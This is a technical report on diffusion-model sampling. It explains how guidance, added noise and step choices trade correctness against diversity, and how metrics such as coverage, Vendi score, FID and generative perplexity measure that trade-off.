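# Correctness and diversity in diffusion sampling: how guidance, self-conditioning and added noise trade valid outputs against varied ones

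## How a diffusion model turns noise into a sample

A diffusion model generates new data, such as images, text, protein structures or completed puzzles, by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. Training produces a neural network that can clean up noisy data. Sampling runs that network, often dozens or hundreds of times, to make one new item. After training, whoever does the sampling still chooses how many steps to take, whether to add fresh noise along the way, and how strongly to steer the output towards a prompt. These choices affect both correctness, the share of outputs that satisfy a stated requirement (a prompt, a rule, a physical test), and diversity, how much the outputs differ from one another. A setting that raises one often lowers the other, by an amount that depends on when during sampling the setting is applied.

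### The denoiser and its clean prediction

Making noise out of data takes no learning. Take an item y, for example an image written as a list of numbers, and add to each number an independent Gaussian random number with standard deviation σ:

x = y + σn

This is the forward process, and σ is the noise level. A small σ makes an image slightly grainy, while a σ far above the spread of the data hides it. *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2022) uses noise levels up to σ = 80 for images whose values have a standard deviation of about 0.5, and at that level the result looks like pure noise. Many papers also shrink the signal as they add noise, so that x = αy + βn. Dividing by α gives the form above, with noise level β/α.

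Going the other way takes a trained network, the denoiser D(x; σ). Training feeds it noisy versions of real items and penalises the squared distance between its output and the original y. Many different clean items could lie behind the same noisy x, so the output with the smallest expected error is their average, each weighted by its probability given x:

D(x; σ) = E[y | x]

This is the clean prediction. It is an average of possible finished samples rather than one of them, so it can be invalid even when all of those samples are valid.

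Suppose the data are single numbers in three tight clusters, centred at 1, 2 and 3, each holding a third of the data with a standard deviation of 0.05. Each cluster is a mode, a separate group of likely outputs. In real data, a mode might be one composition, one protein fold or one puzzle solution. At noise level 1, a noisy value of 3.5 came from the cluster at 3 with probability 70%, from the one at 2 with probability 26%, and from the one at 1 with probability 4%. The clean prediction is therefore 2.67, where there are no data. At noise level 0.1, a noisy value of 2.9 almost certainly came from the cluster at 3, and the clean prediction is 2.98. At noise level 80, the clean prediction is close to 2, the mean of the data, almost regardless of the noisy value. Karras and colleagues show that for photographs, too, the best possible denoiser returns something close to the average image of the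 dataset once the noise is high enough.

The clean prediction also gives the score, the gradient of the log-density of the noisy data, which points in the direction where x becomes more probable fastest. The link between them is Tweedie's formula:

∇ log p(x; σ) = (D(x; σ) − x) / σ²

The noisy density is the data density blurred by a Gaussian, p(x; σ) = ∫ p(y) N(x; y, σ²) dy. Differentiating with respect to x brings a factor (y − x)/σ² inside the integral. Dividing by p(x; σ) then turns the integral into an average over the clean items that could have produced x. This average is the score, and it equals (E[y | x] − x)/σ². So a network trained only to remove noise also learns the score at every noise level. Other networks predict the noise, the score or a velocity. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that all these predictions can be converted into one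 another, so the choice affects the stability of training but not what the model represents.

### One step of sampling

The simplest sampler follows a differential equation, dx/dσ = (x − D)/σ, from high noise down to zero. To get from noise level σ to a lower level σ′, it treats the clean prediction as constant over the step:

x′ = D + (σ′/σ)(x − D)

Each step runs the network, finds the gap between the current state and the clean prediction, and keeps the fraction σ′/σ of that gap. Sampling again starts from 3.5 at noise level 1. The clean prediction is 2.67, so a step to noise level 0.5 lands at 3.09. The clean prediction there is 2.91, and a step to 0.1 lands at 2.95. The next clean prediction is 2.99, and the last step, to zero noise, lands exactly on that prediction, which is a valid sample from the cluster at 3.

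Each run of the network is one function evaluation, the usual measure of how much compute sampling takes. Better solvers use these evaluations more efficiently. Heun's method computes the slope a second time at the end of the step and averages the two slopes, which reduces the error of a step of size h from order h² to order h³. Using this method, Karras and colleagues needed 35 evaluations to generate a 32-by-32-pixel image.

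Karras and colleagues found that the sampling paths are nearly straight at high noise, where they point toward the mean of the data, and at low noise, where they point toward one particular outcome. They bend in a fairly narrow band of noise levels in between. In the three-cluster example, a run settles on 1, 2 or 3 within that band.

### A family of samplers

In the sampler above, only the starting noise is random. Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, also describe a sampler that adds a little fresh noise at each step. It runs the noising process backwards, which a 1982 theorem makes possible using only the score. They showed that the deterministic equation, which they named the probability flow equation, has the same distribution of noisy states as this random process at every noise level. The sampler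 of the earlier denoising diffusion probabilistic models (DDPM) is one way of dividing the random process into finite steps.

The two are members of a continuous family. In the form that Karras and colleagues use, a small fall h in the noise level moves the state to

x′ = x + h(1/σ + β)(D − x) + σ√(2βh) z

where z is fresh Gaussian noise and β ≥ 0 sets how fast new noise replaces old. With β = 0 this is the deterministic sampler, and β = 1/σ gives the reverse process of Song and colleagues. Lai and colleagues prove that any non-negative amount of noise, varying over the run in any way, leaves the intermediate distributions unchanged. Fresh noise spreads the density out, the extra pull towards the clean prediction draws it in, and in the equation for the density the two terms cancel. Neither the denoiser nor the score depends on β, so one can pick it after training. An individual run may well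 end at 3 under one choice and at 1 under another, but the share of runs in each place stays the same.

That guarantee assumes an exact denoiser and infinitely small steps. With learned denoisers and finite steps the samplers come apart, and Drozdova, Nguyen and Fleuret (2026), in *Let It Go or Learn to Self-Correct*, treat the amount of noise as a setting to tune. The stakes can be large: in their Sudoku experiments a change of sampler alone, with no retraining, raised the share of valid grids from 31% to 95%. (The winning sampler lies outside the family. At every step it adds noise to the clean prediction as if that average were a finished item, so even a perfect denoiser would not make it reproduce the data distribution.)

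Flow matching trains a network to predict the velocity at which a state should move along a path from noise to data. With Gaussian noise, this is the same kind of model as diffusion. *ConvergeFlow* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) writes the velocity in terms of the clean prediction D. On the straight path x = ty + (1 − t)n, the velocity is (D − x)/(1 − t), which points from the current state to the clean prediction. Following it amounts to solving the probability flow equation in different variables. Li and colleagues put noise at t = 0 and data at t = 1, while Drozdova and colleagues put data at t = 0, so below, "early" always means high noise and "late" always means low noise.

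### What a perfect sampler would return

With an exact denoiser and infinitely small steps, every sampler in the family reproduces the data distribution. In the three-cluster problem, a third of the samples land near each centre, each group has a spread of 0.05, and almost no samples fall between the clusters. The samples are as correct and as varied as the data, so there is no trade-off to manage. If 2% of the data broke a rule, 2% of the samples would break it too.

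"Exact" has to mean exact for the distribution behind the data, not for the training set. In *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, Marion and Wu (2026) point out that the denoiser with the lowest possible training loss on a finite dataset produces near-copies of the training items. They distinguish novelty (not copying) from fidelity (closeness to the true distribution), and a model that copies has only fidelity. In practice, training stops long before that point, because the time before copying starts grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. *Beyond Sample Copying* (2026) uses a two-dimensional toy model to explain why falling short of the optimal denoiser helps. The optimal denoiser steers runs sharply onto individual training points, and error in the denoiser smooths this steering, which lets the model generalise.

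So some error is useful. It is also where the trouble starts, since nothing confines the smoothing to places where it helps.

### Landing between modes, losing one, narrowing one

Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, trained a diffusion model on 50,000 numbers from the three clusters above and drew 100 million samples. Some fell in the gaps between clusters, where there was no training data. At low noise, the true score jumps sharply at the midpoint between two clusters, which pushes a state towards one or the other. The network had learned a more gradual change, so a state that arrived near the midpoint could stay there. When they ran the same sampler with the true score instead of the network, no in-between samples appeared. More training data, more sampling steps and moving the third cluster from 3 to 4 each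 made in-between samples rarer. On a grid of 25 clusters in two dimensions, they appeared only between clusters that were nearest neighbours.

Similar errors occur with richer data. Aithal and colleagues trained a model on pictures with at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon, and around 5% of its outputs contained the same shape twice. A model trained on 5,000 photographs of hands produced hands with extra or missing fingers. Aithal and colleagues hypothesize, by analogy with the shapes, that the same mechanism causes the finger errors, but this is less certain. Li and colleagues note that in text models, errors in the clean prediction can leave the final state between word vectors, so that it matches no word. Drozdova and colleagues describe Sudoku grids in which every cell looks like a proper digit but the grid as a whole breaks the rules.

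A sampler can also produce valid outputs in the wrong proportions, and in the extreme case it misses a mode. Suppose the cluster at 3 holds a tenth of the data instead of a third, and the other two clusters split the rest evenly. At noise level 0.1, the clean prediction for a value of 2.9 is still 2.98, because predictions near a cluster at low noise barely depend on how much data lies elsewhere. At noise level 1, the clean prediction for 3.5 drops from 2.67 to 2.27. The sampler therefore has to get the proportions right at intermediate noise, where the blurred clusters overlap and the predictions depend on how much data each one holds.

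Dennehy, Muthukumar and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity*, turn this into a bound. They define a sensitivity index that measures how strongly the scores, taken over all noise levels, respond to a change in a cluster's share. The squared error in the learned share is at most the error in the scores divided by this index. For mixtures of Gaussians, they prove that the index stays above a positive floor in any dimension, which is why diffusion models often get proportions right when methods that use only the score of the clean data do not. Some noise schedules lower the index and give one cluster too large a share. Late steps cannot correct this, because by noise level 0.1 the clusters are ten noise-widths apart and runs hardly ever cross between them.

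Narrowing is an easy failure to miss, since every cluster keeps its proper share of the samples but they fall too close to its centre. Coarse steps alone can cause it. Suppose a sampler reaches noise level 0.1 without any error and then jumps straight to zero, returning the clean prediction. That prediction pulls each value four-fifths of the way to the centre of its cluster, so the outputs have a spread of 0.022 within each cluster, compared with 0.05 in the data. A trained network may narrow the samples further, since Karras and colleagues suspect that denoisers trained on squared error tend to remove slightly too much noise.

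Only one of these failures, producing samples between modes, lowers correctness. A sampler that loses or narrows a mode can still pass every validity test. Samples between modes can even raise a diversity score, because they resemble nothing else.

Step size matters for large networks too. Song and colleagues tested samplers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. They used the Fréchet inception distance, which measures the gap between generated and real images, so lower is better. For one of their models, going from 1,000 to 2,000 steps improved the deterministic sampler's score from 15.41 to 10.54. A stochastic sampler on the same model scored 4.98 with 1,000 steps and 4.88 with 2,000, although the two samplers are equivalent in theory.

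### When the data distribution is not the goal

Better networks and finer steps would shrink all of these errors, but many users do not want the data distribution in the first place. They want the sharp photographs and not the blurred ones, or only the proteins that bind a given target. Finite networks also fall short of the quality of their training data, which is the reason *Guiding Diffusion Models with Semantically Degraded Conditions* (2026) gives for the most common remedy, classifier-free guidance. It runs the denoiser with and without the condition (a prompt, say) and extrapolates from one prediction through the other:

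D_guided = D_without + w(D_with − D_without)

A guidance weight of w = 1 gives the ordinary conditional prediction, with no guidance. Some papers use 0 for no guidance, so their weights are 1 lower than the ones here. Raising w above 1 improves fidelity but can significantly reduce diversity, as *Saddle-Free Guidance* (2025) notes.

Guidance is meant to change the target, but it also moves the denoiser away from the states it was trained on. *Learned End-to-End Guidance Schedules for Diffusion Models* (2026) describes how, in a related method that steers by the gradient of a penalty on the clean prediction, sampling error accumulates and artefacts appear as the guided noisy states move further from the unguided ones. Pushing hard enough towards a requirement can therefore reduce correctness as well as variety.

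## Measuring correctness and diversity

Anyone comparing samplers needs separate measures of correctness and diversity, and should choose both before changing any settings. A single score is rarely enough, because some popular scores improve when a sampler produces the same output every time, and others improve when it produces invalid outputs.

### Checking correctness

When a task has explicit rules, a program can check whether an output follows them. *Can Continuous-Time Diffusion Models Generate and Solve Globally Constrained Discrete Problems?* (Drozdova, 2026) counts a Sudoku grid as valid only if every row, column and box is correct. This suits the task but doesn't show how close the invalid grids came, so Drozdova and colleagues also report the share of filled-in cells involved in a violation. On its own, this second measure makes the sampler look better than it is. When only 31%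 of their Sudoku grids were valid, just 4.5% of the cells were involved in a violation.

No program can check whether a picture shows "an astronaut on the moon", so correctness has to be scored using another network. *Diversify Diffusion with Temperature Sampling and Variance-Corrective Time Shifting* (Li, Aksan and colleagues, 2026) uses the VQA score, which is the probability that a vision-language model answers "yes" when given the image and a yes/no question made from the prompt. This score tracks human judgement well, particularly for prompts that combine several objects or attributes, where older scores often saturate. For models that take a class label instead of a prompt, the paper uses the share of images that a pretrained classifier assigns to the requested class.

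*Guidance Matters* (2026) shows that HPSv2 and ImageReward, two networks trained to predict which images people prefer, are biased towards images made with large guidance weights. A new guidance method can therefore score higher just by having the same effect as a larger ordinary guidance weight. *Guidance Matters* corrects for this by finding the ordinary weight equivalent to the new method and comparing the method with ordinary guidance at that weight.

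The usual measure of correctness for proteins is designability, meaning whether some amino-acid sequence would fold into the generated shape. The sampler produces a backbone, the chain of atoms without its side groups. A second network proposes several sequences for that backbone, commonly eight, and a third predicts the structure each would fold into. The backbone passes if at least one predicted structure lies within about 2 ångströms of it, measured as a root-mean-square distance over the atoms. Because the test relies on the folding model's predictions, it is subject to that model's errors, and a pass does not guarantee that the protein will fold in a laboratory.

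For open-ended text, researchers commonly use generative perplexity as a proxy for correctness. It measures how predictable the text is to another language model. Because it has a serious flaw involving diversity, this section covers it after the diversity measures.

### Counting distinct valid answers

Some tasks allow a tester to list every valid answer. For these, *HypoSpace* (2025), a benchmark for generating hypotheses that fit a set of observations, keeps three quantities apart:

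- Validity is the share of outputs that pass the check.
- Uniqueness is the share of outputs that differ from all earlier ones, whether or not they are valid.
- Recovery is the number of distinct valid outputs divided by the number of valid answers that exist. This is coverage at a given number of samples.

Measuring diversity requires a rule for when two answers are the same. *HypoSpace* treats two causal graphs as the same if their labelled edges match. It reduces its genetic models to a standard form before comparing them, so that rewriting the same logic does not count as a new answer. Swapping all the 1s and 2s in a valid Sudoku grid gives another valid grid, and whether that counts as a new answer depends on what the grids are for.

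Coverage has a simple formula when draws are independent. Let p_i be the probability that one draw produces valid answer i. All N draws miss that answer with probability (1 − p_i)^N, so at least one finds it with probability 1 − (1 − p_i)^N. Adding up over the answers gives the expected number of distinct valid answers:

E[distinct valid answers] = Σ_i [1 − (1 − p_i)^N]

At N = 1, the sum equals the validity rate. As N grows, the likely answers appear early and then add nothing more, so the result depends increasingly on the least likely ones.

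Take a task with 20 valid answers. Sampler A is valid 95% of the time, but 90% of its valid outputs are one of two favourite answers, in equal shares, and the rest spread evenly over the other 18. Each favourite has probability 0.95 × 0.90 / 2 = 0.4275, and each of the others has 0.95 × 0.10 / 18 ≈ 0.0053. Sampler B is valid only 60% of the time but has no favourites, so each answer has probability 0.60 / 20 = 0.03. For ten draws:

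A: 2 × (1 − 0.5725¹⁰) + 18 × (1 − 0.9947¹⁰) ≈ 1.99 + 0.93 ≈ 2.9

B: 20 × (1 − 0.97¹⁰) ≈ 5.3

| Draws | Sampler A | Sampler B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 1.91 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 2.16 | 2.29 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 9.4 | 19.0 |

A is ahead for up to three draws and B from the fourth on. A is better for someone who wants one usable answer, and B is better for someone who will look through ten, although four in every ten of B's draws are wasted. *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage* (2026) recommends reporting this whole curve, because settings that look alike at one attempt can differ with more. A single large batch is enough to estimate the curve. If answer i appears c_i times in n draws, the unbiased estimate for k draws is Σ_i [1 − C(n − c_i, k) / C(n, k)], where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

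### How to read a coverage figure

High uniqueness among a model's valid outputs doesn't mean high coverage of the possible solutions. Drozdova and colleagues found very few repeats among the valid outputs in their ordinary test batches. They then drew 500,000 samples from models of the 14-queens problem, which asks for 14 queens on a 14-by-14 board with none attacking another. The models produced between 20.0% and 44.8% of the problem's 365,596 solutions, depending on the training and the sampler.

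That sounds like a heavy bias towards favourite boards, but the formula suggests otherwise. In the best case about 47% of draws were valid, or roughly 235,000 boards. A sampler with that validity and no favourites at all would reach about 47% of the solutions, so 44.8% is close to the ceiling. What held coverage down was mostly the shortage of valid draws. Sudoku gave a different picture: over 1,000 runs on each of 50 puzzles with 2 to 12 completions apiece, a model found 139 of the 297 completions. A completion with even a 1% chance per run would almost certainly turn up in 1,000 runs, so the missing ones were far rarer than that. (Uniqueness across a batch of different puzzles could never have revealed this, since different clues force different grids.)

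A coverage figure is hard to interpret without the number of draws and the coverage an even sampler would reach. With 20 valid answers and 20 draws, a sampler that always returns a valid answer, each with equal probability, finds only 64% of them on average. Coverage also depends on how the solutions in the denominator are counted. *Energy-Based Reasoners* (2026) reports coverage with 20 samples per input, and notes that the code of an earlier benchmark capped the number of solutions at 20 for one task but not for another. For an input with 200 solutions, 20 samples can reach at most 10% coverage without the cap and 100% with it.

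Coverage also can't show how evenly a sampler draws the answers once it has found them all. With 100 draws, B typically has 19 of the 20 answers, and a sampler that draws some answers slightly more often than others might have nearly as many. Small test problems allow a stricter check. *Internal Guidance as a Sampling Method for Tilted Diffusion Models* (McDonald and Bartlett, 2026) includes 4-by-4 Sudoku among problems small enough to compare with exact values. It has 288 valid grids, few enough for a chi-squared test of whether each one appears as often as it should.

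Pass@k, a related measure, is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, averaged over problems. It does not count distinct answers. With independent attempts at a single problem, it depends only on validity, so A and B both score almost 100% at ten draws. Variety can raise pass@k by giving more problems some chance of success. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% at any k, while one that solves every problem 40% of the time scores 40% at k = 1 and quickly approaches 100% as k grows. In *Exploring More to Solve More*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026) raised pass@32 on a set of programming problems from 41.1% to 55.8% with a method that encourages variety.

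### Measuring variety without a list of answers

Nobody can list all valid photographs or proteins, so their diversity has to be measured by comparing samples with each other. One approach is to group similar outputs and count the groups. Protein researchers often cluster only the designable backbones by shape, so that failed designs don't inflate the count. The count depends on how similar two shapes must be to share a cluster, and it grows with the number of samples, so every sampler needs to be tested with the same similarity threshold and number of samples. Diversity and designability have to be reported together to show a trade between them. *Ambient Dataloops* (Rodriguez-Munoz, Daspit and colleagues, 2026) reports both for its retrained protein model, which gained 14.3% in diversity and lost 0.2% in designability.

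The Vendi score avoids the hard threshold. Given n samples, build an n-by-n matrix K of pairwise similarities, with 1 for identical items and 0 for completely different ones. Divide it by n, find its eigenvalues λ_i, and compute

Vendi = exp(−Σ_i λ_i log λ_i)

The result is an effective number of different items, ranging from 1 if all samples are identical to n if none are alike. If any two answers count as either identical or entirely different, the eigenvalues are the shares of samples that give each answer. In a large sample of valid outputs from the example above, sampler A would score 3.4 and sampler B 20, although both can produce all 20 answers. The score does not measure validity. It also depends on the similarity measure, and a measure based mainly on colour will miss differences in composition.

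For image models, recall and coverage compare generated samples with real data. A network first converts all the images to feature vectors. Recall is then the share of real images that lie close to some cluster of generated ones, and coverage is the share of real images with at least one generated image nearby. Both can reveal that a whole type of image is missing, which the Vendi score cannot, but they need reference data that represent the desired outputs. Li, Aksan and colleagues chose the Vendi score because they wanted to move away from the training distribution, towards its rarer modes. In the rest of this report, coverage means the share of valid answers reached.

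The same objection applies to the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which summarises the features of the real images by a mean μ_r and a covariance Σ_r, does the same for the generated images, and computes

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

With a single feature, this is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. Suppose the real data have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A sampler with the right standard deviation but a mean of 0.3 scores 0.09, and so does one with the right mean but a standard deviation of 0.7. The score alone therefore doesn't show whether a sampler is off target or has lost variety.

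FID can also worsen while the images improve. Rodriguez-Munoz and colleagues steered an image model away from the outputs of a model trained on poorer data. As they raised the steering strength from zero to the highest value they tried, an automatic quality score rose from 0.4171 to 0.4213, while FID worsened from 13.03 to 13.23. They attributed the worse FID to lost diversity. That is plausible, but the changes are small, and FID alone cannot confirm it.

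### Why low perplexity can mean collapse

To compute generative perplexity, run each generated text through a fixed language model, often GPT-2 Large, and record the probability that it gives to each token (a word or part of a word). Average the negative log-probabilities and take the exponential. Let G be the distribution of generated texts, R the distribution of the scoring model and L the length in tokens. Then

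log perplexity = −(1/L) E_G[log R(x)] = (1/L) KL(G ‖ R) + (1/L) H(G)

The second equality comes from adding and subtracting log G(x) inside the average. KL(G ‖ R) is the average of log(G(x)/R(x)) over generated texts, and is zero only if G and R match. H(G) is the entropy of the generator, which is high if it spreads its probability over many texts and zero if it always produces the same one. A sampler can therefore lower its perplexity by getting closer to the scoring model or by producing less varied texts. Ordinary perplexity, which scores a model on held-out human text, does not have this problem, because its entropy term is the entropy of human text, which is the same for every model.

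Suppose the scoring model gives one text a probability of 1/2 and each of 50 others 1/100, and treat each text as a single token. A generator that matches this distribution exactly has zero divergence from it and an entropy of 2.65, so its perplexity is 14.1. A generator that always writes the most likely text has zero entropy and a divergence of 0.69, so its perplexity is 2. In *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, Franca and Tong (2026) prove in general that a generator gets the best possible (lowest) perplexity by always producing the scoring model's most likely text.

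A generator can lose half the modes without changing its perplexity. If it matches the scoring model but never produces text on half of that model's topics, the divergence rises by log 2 and, provided both halves are equally predictable, the entropy falls by log 2, so the two changes cancel.

In *Is Your Diffusion Sampler Actually Correct?*, Tang, Yu and colleagues (2026) show that perplexity can fall sharply without the text getting better. They built a simple generator that picks each token based on the one before it, then made likely tokens even likelier. Perplexity fell from 688.4 to 1.27, while the variety of three-token phrases collapsed.

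Researchers therefore usually report unigram entropy as well. They compute −Σ f log f from the token frequencies f within each text, then average over texts. This can detect a text that repeats one word, but not a sampler that produces the same text every time. Franca and Tong demonstrated this with a program that cycles through the 400 most common tokens in a fixed order. It writes the same nonsense on every draw, with a perplexity of 19.6 and a unigram entropy of 5.93. Plaid, a trained diffusion model with 1.3 billion parameters, scored 20.7 and 5.32.

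Position-wise entropy is a better check because it compares texts with each other. It measures how much the first token varies from sample to sample, then the second, and so on, and it is zero if every text is the same. It can still overstate variety because it treats positions separately, so it doesn't penalize a sampler for copying the first half of each text into the second half. Estimating the full entropy H(G) would avoid this problem, but Franca and Tong argue that this would take far more samples than any benchmark can draw.

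Other measures compare generated text with human text. MAUVE, a score from 0 to 1, compares their distributions in the feature space of a language model. It gave the fixed nonsense 0.004 and Plaid 0.896. It is less sensitive to small-scale errors, and Tang and colleagues found that it stayed high for samplers whose token-to-token statistics were clearly wrong. Franca and Tong propose fitting one compressor to the generated text and another to human text, then counting the extra bits that each needs for the other's material. Many extra bits for human text mean that the sampler is missing something that people write, while many extra bits for generated text mean that it produces things people do not write.

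### Comparing samplers fairly

A comparison of two samplers at one setting each may reflect the settings more than the samplers. Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Generative Frontiers*, compared three text diffusion models and found that small changes in temperature, which controls how strongly sampling favours likely tokens, could reverse their ranking. The identity explains why: if the divergence per token stays fixed and the entropy per token falls by 0.3, perplexity falls by 26%, since e^(−0.3) ≈ 0.74.

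To compare models, Pynadath and colleagues vary the temperature and plot each model's whole trade-off curve between perplexity and entropy. One model is closer to the scoring model than another if it has higher entropy at the same perplexity or lower perplexity at the same entropy. The curves can cross, however. A model called Duo came out best when they matched the typical entropy of human text, but another called CANDI did when they matched its perplexity. Both results are valid, and the choice of model depends on the balance of perplexity and entropy the user wants.

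This method assumes that unigram entropy ranks the models in the same order as their true entropy. Pynadath and colleagues consider that reasonable, but the fixed nonsense text is a counterexample. The assumption is safer for comparing one model at different temperatures than for comparing samplers that work differently. Checking for variety between texts takes little effort.

A comparison should also give each sampler the same amount of computation. In their tests of ConvergeFlow, Li and colleagues count every function evaluation, including the extra ones that some sampling methods need. Classifier-free guidance normally takes two evaluations per step, so 50 guided steps should be compared with 100 unguided ones. Drozdova and colleagues tuned their noise levels on one set of puzzles and measured the results on another, so that a sampler could not come out ahead just because its settings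 happened to suit the test puzzles.

Using the same prompts and random seeds for both samplers removes some of the random variation between them, because both start from the same noise. The samplers can then be compared by taking the difference on each prompt and averaging over prompts, with an error bar on that average. Separate error bars for each sampler can hide a consistent gain. On one image model, Li, Aksan and colleagues report a rise in the Vendi score from 13.45 to 13.86, each with an error bar of about ±0.7 (two standard deviations). Those figures alone are not enough to tell whether the gain is real, but the paired differences might be.

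For a validity rate p measured on n independent samples, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). Drozdova and colleagues generated 50 batches of 500 Sudoku grids per sampler. In one comparison, the two best continuous-time samplers averaged 13.3% and 13.1%, a difference too small to distinguish from sampling error, since its standard error is about 0.3 points. Drawing more samples reduces this error but does not measure how much the result would change if the network were trained again. To measure that, they trained three copies of each model and reported the spread.

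Even a fair comparison does not show whether a bad result comes from the network or the sampler. To separate the two, Tang and colleagues generated data from a process with known probabilities, so that they could calculate a perfect denoiser's predictions and feed them to each sampler. Even with these predictions, text samplers that fill in many tokens at once got the statistics wrong when they used few steps, so a better network would not have fixed the problem.

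## Setting the strength of guidance

A higher guidance weight usually makes outputs fit the condition better but vary less. Here the weight stays the same for the whole run. Changing it partway through is discussed next.

### From a classifier to two predictions

Classifier guidance, which Prafulla Dhariwal and Alex Nichol introduced in 2021, can start from a model that knows nothing about the condition c. By Bayes' rule, p(x | c) is proportional to p(x) p(c | x). Taking logarithms and then gradients gives

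∇ log p(x | c) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(c | x)

The diffusion model supplies the first term. The second comes from a classifier trained to recognise c in noisy items, and it points in the direction that makes the classifier more confident. Multiplying this term by a weight w and using Tweedie's formula gives the guided clean prediction:

D_guided = D_without + wσ² ∇ log p(c | x)

At each step, the sampler runs the denoiser and the classifier, then differentiates the classifier's log-probability with respect to the noisy state. It uses this gradient to shift the clean prediction before taking its usual step. With exact networks, a guidance weight of w = 1 gives the conditional distribution. Larger weights favour items that are easy to classify.

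The classifier has to work on noisy data, so an off-the-shelf one is unsuitable. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) points out that a classifier can get the label right while using little of its input, so its gradient may make the image fit the label better without improving the rest of the image.

Ho and Salimans (2022) removed the classifier in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. By Bayes' rule, the gradient of log p(c | x) equals the conditional score minus the unconditional score, which is (D_with − D_without)/σ². Substituting this into the formula above gives the classifier-free formula from earlier, D_without + w(D_with − D_without).

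One network can predict both with and without the label if training blanks out the label in some of the examples. Ho and Salimans found that blanking 10% or 20% of the labels worked about equally well, and that 50% gave a worse trade-off between their two image-quality scores.

Papers define guidance weights differently, so published values need converting before they can be compared. Ho and Salimans use 0 for no guidance, where this report uses 1, so their 0.3 is 1.3 here. In classifier guidance, a classifier strength of g corresponds to a weight of g if the diffusion model is unconditional, and to 1 + g if it already receives the label. Depending on the paper, a strength of 0 can therefore mean that sampling ignores the condition or that it uses the condition without extra guidance.

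### What a constant weight samples

At any one noise level, the guided score is exactly the score of the two noisy densities combined as p(x | c)^w p(x)^(1−w). A whole run does not sample from the same combination of the noise-free densities, rescaled to integrate to 1, although guidance is often described that way. A one-dimensional example shows how large the difference is.

Let the unconditional data have mean 0 and variance 1, let the conditional data have mean 1 and variance 0.5, and set w = 3. Up to a constant, the logarithm of the combined density is

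−3(x − 1)² + x² = −2(x − 1.5)² + constant

This is a Gaussian with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.5.

To find what the sampler produces, write u for σ². Noise adds u to both variances, so the conditional score is −(x − 1)/(0.5 + u) and the unconditional score is −x/(1 + u). The guided score is three times the first minus twice the second. Putting it into the deterministic equation gives

dx/du = 3(x − 1)/(2(0.5 + u)) − x/(1 + u)

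Every solution has the form

x = (2 + 3u)/(1 + u) + k(0.5 + u)^1.5/(1 + u)

where k differs from run to run. At very high noise, the first term is close to 3 and the second is close to kσ. The starting states have mean 0 and standard deviation σ, so k is very nearly a standard normal variable. (Starting at σ = 80 shifts the final mean by only 0.01.) At u = 0, the solution becomes x = 2 + 0.354k. The samples have a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.35, so they lie further out and closer together than the combined density predicts.

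The gap arises because combining the scores of two noisy densities is different from adding noise to the combined density. At noise level 1, the combined density with noise added has mean 1.5 and variance 1.25, but the guided score is that of a Gaussian with mean 2 and variance 1. The guided Gaussian's mean is close to 3 at very high noise and falls to 1.5 only as the noise vanishes. Early steps therefore move samples toward a mean that is too high, and later steps pull them only part of the way back.

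| Weight | Combined density: mean, standard deviation | Deterministic sampler: mean, standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00, 0.71 | 1.00, 0.71 |
| 2 | 1.33, 0.58 | 1.62, 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.50, 0.50 | 2.00, 0.35 |
| 5 | 1.67, 0.41 | 2.33, 0.18 |

Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, derive the correction for any pair of densities. The deterministic sampler produces the combined density multiplied by

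exp(−½w(w − 1) ∫ ‖conditional score − unconditional score‖² dσ²)

where the integral follows the run that ends at x. Runs that pass through regions where the two scores disagree strongly become less likely. In the example, this factor is proportional to exp(−2(x − 2.5)²), which both moves the density outwards and narrows it. Jiang and Ma checked their formula on a toy model with exact scores, and the samples matched it closely, so the gap does not come from poor training.

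Adding fresh noise also changes the result. The same calculation for the reverse process of Song and colleagues gives a mean of 1.75 and a standard deviation of 0.44. The two samplers agree only without guidance. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024) proved in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* that neither kind of sampler produces the combined density in general. A weight tuned with one sampler may therefore be too strong or too weak for another.

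### Guiding with a weaker copy of the model

Classifier-free guidance improves image quality as well as the match to the label, but extra emphasis on the label does not obviously explain the gain in quality. Karras, Aittala and colleagues argue in *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself* (2024) that the conditional and unconditional predictions also differ in quality. The unconditional one has to cover every class and usually gets a small share of the training. One of their ImageNet models had an FID of 2.56 with labels and 11.67 without. A weaker model spreads its density more widely around the data, so moving away from its prediction tends to pull stray samples back toward the data.

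Their method, autoguidance, keeps this second effect and drops the first. Both models receive the same condition, but one is smaller, less trained, or both:

D_guided = D_weak + w(D_strong − D_weak)

Suppose the true conditional data again have mean 1 and variance 0.5. The strong model has learned a variance of 0.6 and the weak one 0.8, both with the correct mean. Solving the guided equation as before gives a final variance of 0.6^w / 0.8^(w−1), and the mean stays at 1 at every weight. A weight of 1.63 restores the true variance of 0.5. At w = 3 the variance is 0.34, so autoguidance can also make the distribution too narrow. But it does not push samples away from other classes, so it can improve quality without strengthening adherence to the condition.

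The method relies on the weak model making the same kinds of error as the strong one, only larger. Karras and colleagues tested this by damaging a good model. Randomly switching off 5% of its units worsened the FID from 2.56 to 4.98, and guiding it with a copy that had 10% switched off brought the FID back to 2.55. In the same test with extra input noise instead, guidance brought the FID from 3.96 back to 2.56. When one model had units switched off and the other had extra noise, guidance did not help at any weight.

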